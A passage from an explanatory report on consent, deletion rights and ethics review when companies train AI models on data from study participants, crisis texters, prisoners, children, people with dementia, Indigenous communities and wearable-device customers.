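The easiest remedy is to state a cut-off date. The company could put day 29 on the consent form and send a reminder a week earlier. Anthropic already emails some participants about its findings, or reserves the right to, so it could also email them a deadline before training on their interviews. A deadline would give people who have doubts a chance to act in time, though it wouldn't allow any more data to be deleted.

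Having a third party keep the key that links participants' names to their codes would make more deletions possible. The European Data Protection Board describes a data trustee as a neutral intermediary between those who hold data and those who use them. A participant could write to the trustee, who would look up her code and tell the company to delete record 4821 without revealing her name. The company still couldn't use the code to look her up. But the key would still exist, so someone could steal it or a court could demand it. The company would also have to pay the trustee for as long as it used the data.

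Participants could also keep their own keys. When a woman joined the study, the app would show her a long random number and store it with her record, but not with her name. She could later send in the number to have the record deleted, and there would be no central list of names and numbers to steal. Many people would lose their number, so this would work better as a backup than as the only method.

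Delaying the training gives people more time to change their minds. The EDPB lists a reasonable interval between collecting data and using it among the safeguards that can support a company's reliance on legitimate interests. It also suggests offering an unconditional opt-out from the start and letting people have their data erased even when the law doesn't require it. But a delay helps little if the company has destroyed the key linking records to participants, because it can't easily carry out their requests.

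The table shows how a trustee and a delay would change the outcome for the four women if the company honours every request it can and its contract requires the outside company to do the same.

| Withdrawal | Original plan | Trustee keeps the key | Trustee keeps the key and training waits until day 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | Company deletes the record before sharing | Same | Same |
| Day 45 | Company deletes the record before sharing, but only if her details identify it | Company deletes the record before sharing | Same as with a trustee alone |
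| Day 75 | Both companies delete their copies before training, but only if her details identify them | Both companies delete their copies before training | Same as with a trustee alone |
| Day 120 | Model has learned from her record, and later models will too unless her details identify it | Model has learned from her record, but later models will not | Both companies delete their copies before training |

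The trustee alone is enough for the women who withdraw on days 45 and 75, but the woman who withdraws on day 120 also needs the delay. A woman who withdrew on day 200 would still be too late to keep her data out of the first model. If the model were small, the company could retrain it every six months without the records of people who had withdrawn, and retire the old version. It could then tell her the date it would stop using the model trained on her heartbeat.

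## People who are less free to refuse

The four women in the heart study could have refused to join without losing anything they needed. Other people face similar clauses from a weaker position. Someone in a crisis may be unable to take in what she is agreeing to. Someone who depends on the organisation that asks may understand the clause but be unable to refuse without losing something she needs. A child, or an adult with advanced dementia, may lack the legal capacity to agree, so someone else decides. A member of a small community may freely agree to a use that harms neighbours who were never asked.

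Ethicists often call all these people "vulnerable", but they need different protections. Plainer consent wording might help a person in crisis a little, but it doesn't help a prisoner who has only one way to phone home.

### Crisis Text Line and Loris

Crisis Text Line is an American charity whose trained volunteers have answered text messages from people in distress since 2013. Some are thinking about suicide, and some are children. The charity said in the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship* that everyone who texted received an automatic reply with the terms of service and privacy policy, and that all texters consented to them. Reierson (2024), a former volunteer, points out in *Commentary on “Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships”* that these terms gave the charity broad control of the data for any purpose.

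In 2016, Crisis Text Line's web page for researchers who wanted data ruled out commercial use with the words "Never ever ever". Reierson found that this language was gone by late July 2017. Loris.ai was founded as a for-profit company that November, and in January 2018 it obtained a licence to use de-identified transcripts of crisis conversations. Nancy Lublin, a co-founder of the charity, was chief executive of both organisations. According to boyd (2022), in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*, the charity kept a significant share in Loris and the right to a seat on its board.

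Loris had access to the transcripts after the charity removed personal details. The charity called them anonymised, but "de-identified" is more accurate. boyd explains that researchers who used similar data had to sign contracts promising not to re-identify anyone, because this might still be possible, and that the agreement with Loris followed the same model.

According to boyd, the board had approved something like a training business. Volunteers kept reporting that the skills they learned on the line helped them at work, and companies might pay to teach those skills to their staff. By March 2018 Loris was offering a test version of customer-service software. It later sold AI that judged a customer's mood from a chat and helped the company's agent write a suitable reply. Loris advertised that the product's intelligence came from analysing nearly 200 million messages.

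When Politico reported the arrangement on 28 January 2022, the charity said the story had "cherry-picked and omitted information" about its privacy policies, according to Vice's *Crisis Text Line and the Silicon Valleyfication of Everything*. It argued that the relationship had always been public and the data secure. The charity had also needed money. Its income was $2.6 million in 2017, compared with $49 million in 2020, according to Mashable's *Crisis Text Line tried to monetize its users*. boyd voted for Loris for another reason, hoping that fewer people would need a crisis line if more people learned to calm others down. The charity's current chief executive, Trujillo (2025), says in *Response From Crisis Text Line* that it never gained financially from sharing the data.

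Critics thought the deal would have been unacceptable even with better security. EPIC (2022), a privacy group, wrote that commercial use of such intimate messages "crosses an ethical line", no matter how carefully the charity removed names. The charity had quoted EPIC's earlier praise of it as a "model steward of personal data", but EPIC replied that it had been praising data sharing with academics and that nobody had told it about Loris. The charity's data ethics committee apparently didn't know either, according to *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent*.

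Brendan Carr, a member of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), also wrote to demand that the sharing stop. Three days after Politico's story, Crisis Text Line announced in *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* (2022) that it had ended its relationship with Loris and asked the company to delete the data. It added that Loris had not accessed any data since the beginning of 2020. boyd wrote that she would have voted against creating Loris if she had known at the time what she had since learned.

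The charity's request covered data but didn't mention the models Loris had built. Loris told Politico that its AI had since "evolved" to include data from online shops and other businesses, but that doesn't mean Loris had removed what the AI learned from people in crisis.

It is less obvious what the charity should have told texters. WIRED's *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line's Data Sharing* describes a hypothetical automatic reply that honestly explains that the conversation will help a for-profit company build a customer-support tool, and asks whether the reader would keep texting. Some people wouldn't, and one of them might be in danger. But a vague notice misleads people, so the start of a crisis conversation is a bad time to ask about commercial reuse at all.

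The charity could instead have ruled out commercial reuse unless a texter agreed later. It could ask for that agreement in a separate question on the optional survey it already offers after each conversation. Texters can have their data deleted by sending a code word, but boyd recalls that the board relied on counsellors to explain this to texters who asked, and a person in distress is unlikely to ask.

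Some uses of the data don't require asking people for permission. boyd thought it would have been unethical not to use past conversations to train Crisis Text Line's volunteers, since this directly helped the next person in crisis. The British helpline Shout, which runs on Crisis Text Line's software, set a similar limit by contract. It told the BBC that Crisis Text Line could use Shout's anonymised data only to provide and improve the platform for Shout's service.

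### When refusing costs too much

According to Trujillo, texters have to consent to the policy to use the service, so even a texter who calmly reads all of it and objects must accept it or go without the service. Trujillo also reports that about two-thirds of respondents to the charity's survey appear to have no access to professional mental health support. For many texters, then, the alternative to accepting the policy may be no help at all. Asking for consent after the conversation would be fairer, but only if texters trust that saying no will not affect the help they get next time.

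Health privacy law often doesn't help people in this position. *Advancing a Consent-Forward Paradigm* (2024) notes that US law treats mental health data from most online services as non-clinical, so the usual health data rules don't apply. People can also be much more dependent than a texter is. Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* describes tests of biometric and payment systems in refugee camps. A refugee who needs the payment can hardly refuse the test. The article also describes families who received free housing in return for taking part in a permanent marketing experiment.

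Among people in dependent positions, prisoners get the most protection under US research rules. The US health department, HHS, adds protections for them to the Common Rule in *Subpart C*, because imprisonment may prevent a "truly voluntary and uncoerced decision". At least one member of the IRB must be a prisoner or a suitable prisoner representative. The IRB must check that the rewards of taking part are not so great, compared with ordinary prison food, medical care and earnings, that they distort a prisoner's judgement. It also needs assurance that parole boards will ignore participation.

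The study must also fit one of a few permitted categories. According to HHS, one covers the causes and effects of imprisonment and crime, and another covers prisons or prisoners as such. Studies in these two categories may involve only minimal risk and inconvenience. Other categories cover conditions that particularly affect prisoners, and practices likely to improve participants' health or wellbeing. A study meant to collect prisoners' heart recordings for a commercial detector would be hard to fit into any of them.

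These protections are narrow. eCFR's *Permitted research involving prisoners*, the official online text, applies the categories to research that HHS conducts or supports and that isn't exempt from the Common Rule, so a study that a company paid for itself could fall outside them. HHS applies the protections to someone jailed after a study starts, but exempt research may include prisoners who are only incidentally part of a broader group, according to NIH's *Research Involving Prisoners*. Removing identifiers can take prisoners' data outside the rules, as it can with anyone else's data. The limits also affect what officials know, and an HHS document describes the coverage of the department's own database of prison studies as severely limited.

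Outside research, Securus Technologies, which runs phone services in US prisons, began building AI tools from its call recordings in 2023. Prison Phone Justice's *An AI Model from Securus Aims to Expand Phone Call Monitoring*, drawing on a report in MIT Technology Review, says that the company developed one model from seven years of calls in Texas prisons. By late 2025, it had spent about a year piloting a broader model at sites it would not name. The model flags conversations with signs that people are planning crimes, and human staff decide whether to act. The account of the training comes largely from the company's president, Kevin Elder, who had no obvious reason to invent it. It includes no independent evidence of how well the model works.

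The callers had not joined a study or signed a research consent form, so this is not a case of researchers interpreting broad consent too loosely. Prisoners were told that Securus recorded their calls, but they probably didn't know that the recordings could train a model. The recordings also captured their relatives' voices. For many prisoners the phone is the only way to talk to their families, so even a clear notice would have left them little choice.

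Prisoners and their families also paid for the calls. Bianca Tylek, who runs the prisoners' rights group Worth Rises, objected that Securus was charging people while collecting their data. In October 2025 the FCC voted to raise its planned caps on call prices and to let companies pass on some costs of recording and monitoring, so prisoners and their families could help pay for the system that learns from their calls.

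Removing callers' names would offer limited protection, because other companies are developing tools that recognise voices. *New AI listens to every prison call to identify speakers* (Stan, 2026) reports on one that LEO Technologies launched in July.

### Children who later become adults

If a nine-year-old with a stammer reads stories aloud for an HHS-funded university study of speech, the researchers normally need a parent's permission. If the IRB judges that children like her can give assent, the researchers also need hers, which means active agreement rather than a mere failure to object.

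The girl can assent to reading stories into a microphone, but she would understand little of a clause about product improvement. Her parents can only guess how she will feel at 25 about a company using her childhood voice. Parents make many lasting decisions for their children, but usually for the child's own benefit. Her parents have much less reason to decide now whether a company may use her recordings for a future voice assistant.

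Under OHRP guidance, researchers who enrolled a child with parental permission need her own consent if they still work with her identifiable data after she reaches adulthood, unless an IRB waives this requirement. *Genomics, Big Data, and Broad Consent* advises researchers to consider whether to tell participants, once they reach adulthood, where their stored samples are and whether they can withdraw them. It also mentions "DNA on loan", an arrangement in which a sample remains the property of the person who gave it.

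Researchers who take adult consent seriously have to keep the key until the girl turns 18, perhaps with a trustee, and keep her recordings out of general commercial models until she can give or refuse consent. Nobody has to make her recordings available to a company, even if a nine-year wait seems absurd to that company.

The Federal Trade Commission addressed AI training when it revised its children's privacy rule in 2025. The rule requires online services to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. Under the revision, services also need separate consent to disclose the data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. In its explanation of the rule, the FTC wrote that disclosing children's data to train or develop AI is not integral. The maker of a reading app therefore can't require parents to let it send recordings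 to an AI developer for training as a condition of using the app. Most of the new requirements have applied since April 2026.

The revised rule doesn't ban AI training on children's data. A company training its own model must tell parents how it will use the data and get their general consent, but it doesn't need the separate consent, which covers disclosure to others. It may keep the data only as long as reasonably necessary for the purpose for which it collected the data. The rule doesn't cover children aged 13 or over, or most charities, so it would not have protected a 15-year-old who texted Crisis Text Line.

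### A voice recording after a diagnosis of dementia

People with dementia may pause more, lose words or repeat themselves. Researchers record them describing a picture, sometimes year after year, and train models to detect these changes. Suppose a woman of 70 with mild memory loss joins such a study and signs a clause that allows "research and product improvement". By 74 she can no longer follow an explanation of what her recordings are for. A company then asks to use them to improve a general voice assistant.

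Her consent may have been valid when she signed, but losing capacity doesn't widen what she agreed to. If the voice assistant falls outside the original consent, someone else would have to agree on her behalf. The Common Rule allows a legally authorised representative to consent to research for an adult who cannot. State or local law determines who that is, and where no law applies, an institution can use its policy on who may consent for another person outside research. IRBs must add safeguards for people with impaired decision-making, but the rule has no separate section protecting them, as it does for children and prisoners.

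A woman with dementia might have her daughter as her representative. The daughter may know that her mother wanted to help other people with dementia, and could reasonably agree to a model that detects the disease earlier. She is much less likely to know what her mother would have thought of a shopping assistant, and an open-ended clause would require her to guess about products that don't exist yet. Being generous to patients is different from being generous to any company that asks, even if the daughter could fairly say that her mother would have agreed to almost anything. Unless her mother left clear wishes, it is hard to see how open-ended commercial use follows her wishes or protects her interests.

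The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, sets a similar limit on research that would normally need consent. The research must be connected with the condition that impairs the person or with its treatment. Researchers must also consult someone such as a relative, and stop if the participant appears to object. A dementia detector could meet the first requirement, while an ordinary voice assistant probably couldn't. A speech recogniser designed to understand people with dementia would be harder to judge.

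Capacity also depends on the decision. At 74 the woman may be able to decide whether to describe a picture today, even if she can't weigh up a permanent commercial licence. Researchers should therefore keep asking her about what she can still decide, and stop recording if she becomes distressed, whatever her daughter has signed.

If a participant may later lose capacity, the best time to agree on future uses of her recordings is when she joins the study. The consent form could ask which kinds of AI model she would still want the recordings to train after she loses capacity, and whom she trusts to withdraw them for her. Otherwise she may have a right to withdraw that she can no longer use and that nobody else knows about.

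### The Havasupai and harm to a group

The Havasupai are a small Native American tribe who live in and around the Grand Canyon. In the early 1990s, researchers from Arizona State University collected blood from members, who were worried about the tribe's high rate of diabetes. The consent form described broader research on the causes of "behavioral/medical disorders". Researchers at the university and elsewhere later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the ancient migrations of the tribe's ancestors.

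Members who thought they had given blood for diabetes research learned of the other studies in 2003, and the tribe sued. In 2010 the university's governing board agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members and return the remaining samples. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the broad wording covered the later research.

Some of the harm came from what happened to the blood itself, because the Havasupai are among the communities that prohibit parts of the body from living on outside it or after death. Fisher and Layman, who describe this prohibition, recommend consulting tribal leaders on how long to keep samples, how to destroy them and whether to bless them first.

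Other harms would have remained even if nobody could link a sample to a person. A paper on inbreeding among the Havasupai can stigmatise every member, including those who gave no blood. Research on migration can contradict the tribe's account of its origins. Someone who signs a consent form can accept risks to herself, but she has no authority to accept them for everyone else. A model trained on a community's data could harm that community's members in the same way.

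Indigenous data governance starts from the idea that a people has rights over data about it, in addition to the rights of each person. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the best-known statement of this in 2019 as the CARE principles:

- **Collective benefit:** the community should gain from the use of the data.
- **Authority to control:** Indigenous peoples should be able to govern data about them.
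- **Responsibility:** those who use the data should be accountable for how they support the community.
- **Ethics:** people's rights and wellbeing should be the main concern throughout the data's life, including future uses.

First Nations in Canada use a related set of principles called OCAP, for ownership, control, access and possession. Possession matters because a community that physically holds the data can enforce its own decisions without relying on a university.

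These principles would have required the researchers who used the Havasupai samples to return to the tribe for permission before studying schizophrenia or migration, even if every donor's consent form had covered both. The tribe could have approved the diabetes research and refused the rest.

Where community approval is required, leaders may refuse a study that patients in the community badly want, or approve one that a minority hates. Members who live in a distant city may have little say. A tribe at least has a recognised government that can decide, but no such body exists for people with depression or people who have texted a crisis line.

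### What happens if they are left out

Strict protections can harm the people they are meant to protect. A speech recogniser trained only on healthy adults may cut off a person with dementia when she pauses, or misunderstand a child with a stammer. If developers leave both groups out of the training data because consent is too difficult to obtain, their products may be useless to the people who would benefit most from voice control.

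Crisis Text Line is an even stronger example. When too many people text at once, the charity analyses their first messages to decide who is at greatest physical risk and should get help first. Such a system would be very difficult to build without messages from people in crisis. boyd admits to struggling with this for years, partly because the signals can be biased, but concluded that the charity had a duty to keep improving the system even without texters' direct consent.

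This argument supports including people's data in models that serve them. It does not support Loris, because a texter in distress gains nothing when software helps a shop answer complaints. In prisons, the argument may even count against including people's data. A model that processed prisoners' speech more accurately might lead to fewer false accusations, but it would also make it easier to watch them. A model's poor performance on a group's data is a reason to collect more of it only if the group would want the model to work.

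Several protections would still allow people to be included in models that help them. The table compares them.

| Protection | Where it fits best | What developers can still do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commercial reuse by default | Crisis lines, prisons and other services people can't easily refuse | Improve the service itself | The organisation may stretch what counts as the service |
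| Fresh consent | Texters after a crisis, children at adulthood | Use the data of those who agree | Many may not reply, and some can't be found |
| A representative with limited authority | Adults who have lost capacity | Build models related to the person's condition | The representative may misjudge her wishes |
| Community approval | Tribes and others with a recognised way of deciding | Use data on terms the community accepts | Some members may disagree with the decision |

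A developer that asked for fresh consent might still have enough data. Trujillo reports nearly 10 million conversations in the United States. If texters later agreed to the reuse of only 2%, the developer would have almost 200,000. The bigger problem is that people who had recovered might be more likely to answer than those still in danger, so a model trained on their messages could miss the people it most needed to recognise. A follow-up text could also reach a phone that an abusive partner reads.

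For a system that decides whom to help first, it therefore makes more sense to use all texters' messages under strict controls, keep the model inside the service and honour deletion requests. Customer-service software doesn't need a representative sample of people in crisis, so its developer can use only messages from people who agree, or use other data.

Community control can help create training data. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, asked speakers of Māori to record phrases for speech recognition and collected about 300 hours in ten days. It kept control of the recordings and wrote a licence intended to ensure that Māori people benefit from their use.

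## Who reviews studies run by companies

Māori speakers recorded phrases for Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster from their own community. Most people who join a company's study have no such tie to the company, so independent review of its plans matters more to them. In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) usually does this review, but companies can legally run many studies of people without one.

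### When American law requires an IRB

A study generally needs review by an institutional review board (IRB) if a federal agency conducts or funds it, because the Common Rule then applies. It also needs review if it is a clinical investigation of a drug, medical device or other product that the FDA regulates, even if a company pays for all of it. Otherwise, the usual reason for review is that an institution has promised it. Many universities send all their research on people to an IRB, whoever pays for it. The Government Accountability Office's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) notes that institutions may set their own requirements in addition to the federal ones.

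Suppose an AI company interviews 1,000 nurses about how they use its chatbot and later trains a model on the transcripts. The company pays for the interviews itself and has never promised to use an IRB, and its general chatbot is not a medical device. Federal law therefore does not require an ethics review of either the interviews or the training. If a university professor helped design the interviews, her university's rules might require its IRB to review the study, but the board might look only at her part of the work.

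A few states go further. Maryland requires anyone who does research on people there to follow the federal rules, regardless of who pays. New York and Virginia have laws covering some research that the federal rules don't, and California requires consent to medical experiments. The California law wouldn't help the nurses, because an interview is not a medical experiment. Maryland's law would help them more, but it uses the federal definition of research, so the company could still argue that its interviews weren't research.

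Many medical journals require authors to report whether an ethics committee approved their study, and NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, asks about ethics review in its checklist for authors. Authors answer these questions at the end of a project, so a company that wants its scientists to publish has a reason to arrange a review in advance. These rules don't apply to a company that publishes its findings only on its own website or not at all.

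### Research or product improvement

Even when the Common Rule applies, it covers only research, which it defines as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Such knowledge holds beyond the people or place in the study. For example, a hospital that measures whether reminders get its own nurses to wash their hands more often is improving its service, but it is doing research if it designs the project to find out whether such reminders work in hospitals generally. OHRP's guidance says that a plan to publish does not by itself make a project research, because people publish accounts of many activities that aren't research.

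A company can describe almost any study as an attempt to improve its product. For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users, showing some fewer posts with positive words and others fewer posts with negative words. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, reported that people who saw fewer positive posts then used fewer positive words themselves, though the effect was tiny. The users did not know they were in an experiment, but the researchers treated their acceptance of Facebook's data use policy as informed consent.

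The IRB at Cornell University, where Hancock worked, decided that it did not need to review the project because Facebook had run the experiment independently and Hancock had seen only the results. After a public outcry, the journal that had published the study issued an expression of concern. The journal acknowledged that a private company had no duty to follow the Common Rule, but raised concerns about how Facebook had handled consent and opting out. Two law professors argued that the experiment had broken Maryland law, though no court ruled on their argument.

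In 2022, the federal advisory committee SACHRP considered whether collecting data only to train or test an AI algorithm counts as research. Some people argue that it doesn't, since the aim is a working algorithm. SACHRP accepts this if developers will only ever apply the algorithm to the original dataset. If they intend it for a wider community, or for data not yet collected, the committee considers the work equivalent to developing a diagnostic test and thinks it should have the same degree of regulatory oversight.

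When a company tests a new diagnostic device on people's samples, the FDA counts those people as research subjects even if nobody can tell whose samples they are. Since 2006 the agency has let some studies of leftover, unidentifiable samples go ahead without consent, but it still expects an institutional review board (IRB) to review them. If regulators treated AI the same way, a company training a model on heart recordings could not avoid review just by removing the names.

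Suppose the company with the heart study wants to train a model to detect irregular heartbeats using participants' recordings. One manager proposes this as a research study, and another as product improvement for the next watch. Both proposals involve the same recordings, engineers and code.

| | Proposed as research | Proposed as product improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | Find out whether wrist recordings can reveal irregular heartbeats | Reduce false alarms on the next watch |
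| Common Rule, if there is federal money | Applies, though the work may be exempt | The company can argue that it doesn't apply |
| Company policy of sending research to an IRB | The IRB reviews the proposal | Managers and lawyers approve it |
| FDA rules, if the detector is a medical device | Apply to clinical testing | Apply to clinical testing |
| SACHRP's position | Oversight like a diagnostic test | The same, because people outside the study will use the model |

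SACHRP's approach depends on where the company will use the model. If the engineers wanted a model only to find noisy stretches in the study's own recordings, SACHRP would accept that building it was not research. This test is easier to apply than one based on managers' aims, because a company usually knows whether it means to put a model in a product.

SACHRP's position would still give participants only limited protection. The committee thought that an existing exemption could cover much AI research that reuses data, and that IRBs would very likely waive consent for the rest. It expected stronger protection when researchers collect data to develop AI, for example with a new mobile device, because they would then need participants' informed consent. It also warned that most IRBs would ignore harms to groups because, under the Common Rule, they should not consider the long-range effects of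 applying research findings.

The health department terminated SACHRP, which could only advise, on 31 March 2025, according to HHS's *SACHRP Committee*. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, reports that OHRP, the office that oversees IRBs, shrank that spring to about 10 staff, compared with about 40 at full strength. Federal guidance on when AI development counts as research may take a long time to arrive.

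### Who reviews the work in practice

Some companies have set up their own review boards. In *Human Participants in AI Research*, McKee (2023) lists Microsoft Research's Ethics Review Program, begun in 2013, and the Institutional Review Committee at Google DeepMind, where McKee works, begun in 2019. Facebook, now Meta, developed an internal process after the emotion experiment. Jackman and Kanerva (2015), who worked there, describe it in *Evolving the IRB*. Managers who know the subject review proposals first and pass sensitive ones to a group of employees from several departments. None of these companies appears to publish how often its reviewers reject a project.

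Other companies hire an outside review board. Apple paid Advarra to review its Heart and Movement Study, and Google paid the same firm to review its study of health age.

Some studies that OpenAI ran with university partners had approval from an institutional review board (IRB). *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a paper by OpenAI staff and academic economists, analysed more than a million conversations and reports approval from Harvard's IRB. A trial that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab, in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks, also had IRB approval. OpenAI does not seem to have promised IRB review for all its research on users.

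Anthropic does not appear to have named an ethics board for its interviews with professionals or with Claude users, though one may have reviewed them. When Li warned that she could identify some of the scientists, Anthropic itself decided whether the transcripts should stay online. Under the Common Rule, an IRB can suspend a study if participants come to unexpected serious harm. With a board, someone other than the publisher could at least have made a decision.

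Many AI papers don't name a reviewer either. McKee used a language model to read 9,556 papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS (2021 and 2022) and AAAI (2021 to 2023), and identified 838 that had collected new data from people. Of these, 25.8% confirmed independent ethics review, 17.5% consent and 24.6% payment. The paper's abstract reports all three as fewer than one in four, but the share for review is slightly higher.

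Of the NeurIPS papers, 53.6% reported ethics review and 43.8% reported consent, compared with 9.9% and 2.6% of the AAAI papers. The NeurIPS checklist may explain part of the gap, though the conferences also attract different kinds of work. If so, a checklist is an easy way to get researchers to arrange a review, or at least to report one.

McKee counted what authors reported, so some studies may have been reviewed even though their papers don't mention it. The count covers university research as well as company research. It also includes papers whose authors paid people to label data, and AI researchers disagree about whether such workers are research participants. No comparable count seems to exist for later conferences, so reporting may have improved since.

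### Boards that charge for reviews

Advarra is an independent IRB, often called a commercial IRB, which means it has no affiliation with the organisations that conduct or sponsor the research. Independent IRBs made up 2% of the roughly 2,300 American boards in GAO's 2021 data. They reviewed 48% of the studies GAO examined for that year, compared with 42% for university boards. In 2012, the independent boards' share was 25%. All these studies tested investigational drugs, so the figures don't show who reviews studies of watches or chatbots. FDA officials told GAO that the pandemic had restricted research at universities and hospitals in 2020 and 2021, so part of the rise may be temporary.

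Two companies, Advarra and WCG, accounted for about 92% of the drug research that independent boards reviewed in 2021. Both grew by taking over smaller boards, with backing from private equity firms, which generally buy businesses to sell them later at a profit. Most of the 11 experts GAO consulted worried that pressure for profit or speed may have made such boards less attentive to possible harms to participants. Three thought for-profit boards might be more inclined to approve a study quickly to please a client.

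A board's investors may also own part of a company whose research the board reviews. To guard against such conflicts, some independent boards told GAO that they forbid members to own shares in the company that runs the board, and some said they prevent investors from seeing the studies under review. These measures are voluntary, because neither the Common Rule nor the FDA's regulations require boards to manage such conflicts.

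University boards also have conflicts of interest, because their institutions earn money from the research they approve. GAO cites a 2015 survey of board members at academic institutions. Among those who reported conflicts, a quarter had voted on a study in which they had one. On the other hand, one expert told GAO that boards backed by private equity had well-trained staff and plenty of resources, which gave people confidence in their reviews.

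Nobody knows which kind of board protects participants better. GAO found that federal agencies had not assessed how well IRB reviews protect people, partly because there are no validated measures. In an undercover GAO investigation reported in 2009, one of three independent boards approved a study of a fictitious medical device. OHRP aims to conduct only three or four routine inspections a year. *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight* (Arnold Ventures, 2026) argues that a board could pass an inspection while approving studies that put patients at unreasonable risk, and calls for the health department to set performance standards. For a participant in a company's study, IRB approval is therefore useful evidence that someone outside the research team read the plan, but weak evidence that the plan was reviewed well.

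### Participants and customers

Interaxon, a Canadian company, sells Muse, a headband that records the brain's electrical activity during sleep and meditation. The Muse website describes research with the headband, including an eight-week study of people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A volunteer in a university study of that kind would normally sign a consent form that an ethics committee had approved, while someone who bought the headband to sleep better would accept a privacy policy instead.

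In November 2026, *Science* published a year-long investigation of such products. *Muse sleep band users weren't told their brain data was training AI* (Bradbury, 2026) reports that Interaxon had trained a brain foundation model on about 50,000 hours of customers' recordings without explicitly telling them. Interaxon removed names and email addresses first. When *Science* asked about the training, the company's chief marketing officer agreed that users should be explicitly informed, and Interaxon added it to the privacy policy. Tech Times UK's *Muse Users' Brain Data Was Used To Train AI* (2026) points out that the company had already trained the model by then.

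Companies other than Interaxon were doing this too. Tom's Hardware's *Wearable sleep trackers are using your brainwaves to train AI models* reports that companies selling such devices have accumulated tens of millions of hours of brain recordings, and that several are using them to develop foundation models. *Science* reviewed 57 companies that collect brain data. Only six explicitly ruled out selling the data, and more than two-thirds allowed it to be transferred if the company was acquired. Eleven had privacy policies that covered only website visitors, and four had no policy.

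American law probably would not have required an IRB to review Interaxon's training. There is no sign that a federal agency paid for it or that the company had promised ethics review. Interaxon calls Muse "a general wellness product" and says it is not a medical device, which may keep it outside the FDA's research rules. Those rules could apply if, for example, the company tested a version meant to detect seizures. Models of this type may learn to recognise seizures, but according to Tech Times UK, the investigation did not establish whether Interaxon's can.

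Davis Wright Tremaine's *All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule* (2026) identifies the ban on unfair or deceptive business practices as the main federal protection for American customers' brain data. The ban doesn't require a company to post a privacy policy or let customers delete their data. HIPAA doesn't cover a company that sells a device directly to customers without involving a hospital or another organisation under HIPAA. State laws fill some of the gaps, but they define brain data differently from one another. Vermont recently recognised a right to the privacy of this data, but its law provides no way to enforce it.

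A brain model intended for wide use would need oversight under SACHRP's reasoning, whether the recordings came from volunteers or customers. But the committee recognised that researchers can often reuse data from another setting under an exemption. This is hard to justify for customers, who need an explanation of the research more than volunteers do but are less likely to get one. A volunteer knows she is helping with research, while someone who bought a sleep tracker has less reason to expect that anyone will study her brain.

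### Reviewing from inside the company

An outside board may never see a project like Interaxon's training, because the company can treat it as product development. The best argument for an internal board is that it can review any project that uses people's data, whatever managers call it, and ask for changes before the engineers start.

Internal reviewers may also understand the technology better than institutional committees. McKee notes that these committees may not know what the latest models can do, and recommends asking colleagues for feedback as well as getting a formal review. A reviewer who doesn't know that a language model can memorise a sentence may not ask whether the developers removed duplicates from the interview transcripts.

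Speed is a weaker argument for letting companies review their own studies, because a company that finds a university board too slow can hire a faster independent one. In GAO's small sample, two independent boards took about three weeks to give final approval, while two boards affiliated with research institutions took about 18 weeks, which is too long for a team that retrains its model every month.

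The main objection, which also applies to Mayo Clinic's One Table, is that the reviewers work for the organisation that wants the approval. McKee's guidelines say that reviewers should not stand to gain financially from the results, but employees who own shares in their employer may well do so.

Secrecy makes it hard to tell how often such interests affect a decision. Companies can keep a board's decisions confidential, and McKee warns that those studying advanced language models may also require participants to sign confidentiality agreements. Even if an agreement lets participants disclose harm, its legal language may scare them out of reporting a risk or make them think they will lose their payment. Any complaints may then reach only the company.

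Companies could reduce both problems without giving up internal review. Federal rules require every IRB to have at least one member with no connection to the institution, though GAO notes that this member need not be present for a vote. A company could give outsiders half the seats on its board and require some of them to be present whenever it votes on training with participants' data. It could also publish how many projects the board approved, changed and refused each year, which would reveal no trade secrets. An outside board should make the final decision about any model the company plans to sell, because that is when the company has the most to gain from approval.

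### What a reviewer would need to see

A board usually reviews a study before the first participant joins, when researchers may not have thought of the model that the data will train. Federal rules require IRBs to have procedures to ensure that researchers report changes before making them. But if a company trains a new model on de-identified data three years later, it may treat the work as a separate project, or as something that isn't research on people. Advarra's board approved the Heart and Movement Study, but that approval alone doesn't show whether the board considered the motion model and the meal analysis that researchers built from the study.

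To judge later training, a reviewer would need:

- the consent forms participants signed, and a record of who refused or withdrew;
- a description of what the model is for, who will be able to use or adapt it, and which uses the company rules out;
- a list of all the training data, including data from other sources, and the name of whoever holds any key to participants' identities;
- the contracts for sharing the data or the model, and an account of who stands to profit;
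- tests of whether the model reveals participants' data and whether it works equally well for different groups.

The test results don't exist until the company has trained the model, so the reviewer would have to look at the project twice, once before training and again before release. At the first review, she could still keep someone's record out of the training data. By the second, she could only limit the model's use, ask for retraining or stop the release.

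A reviewer at a company would need the company's explicit permission to consider harm to people who were never in the study, which most IRBs would leave out. Stanford University created a separate Ethics and Society Review board in 2020 to consider the wider effects of research. A company could create a similar board or add these effects to its existing review.

A board should approve a model for a particular use. If it approves a heartbeat detector for watches and the company later wants to offer the detector to insurers, the company should have to ask again. Someone also has to check that the company asks. Only two of the six independent boards in GAO's sample routinely visited research sites, and two others expected sponsors to oversee the sites and report problems. If the company keeps a dated list of the records in each training run, it could note which approval covered them and let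 the board inspect the list at any time.
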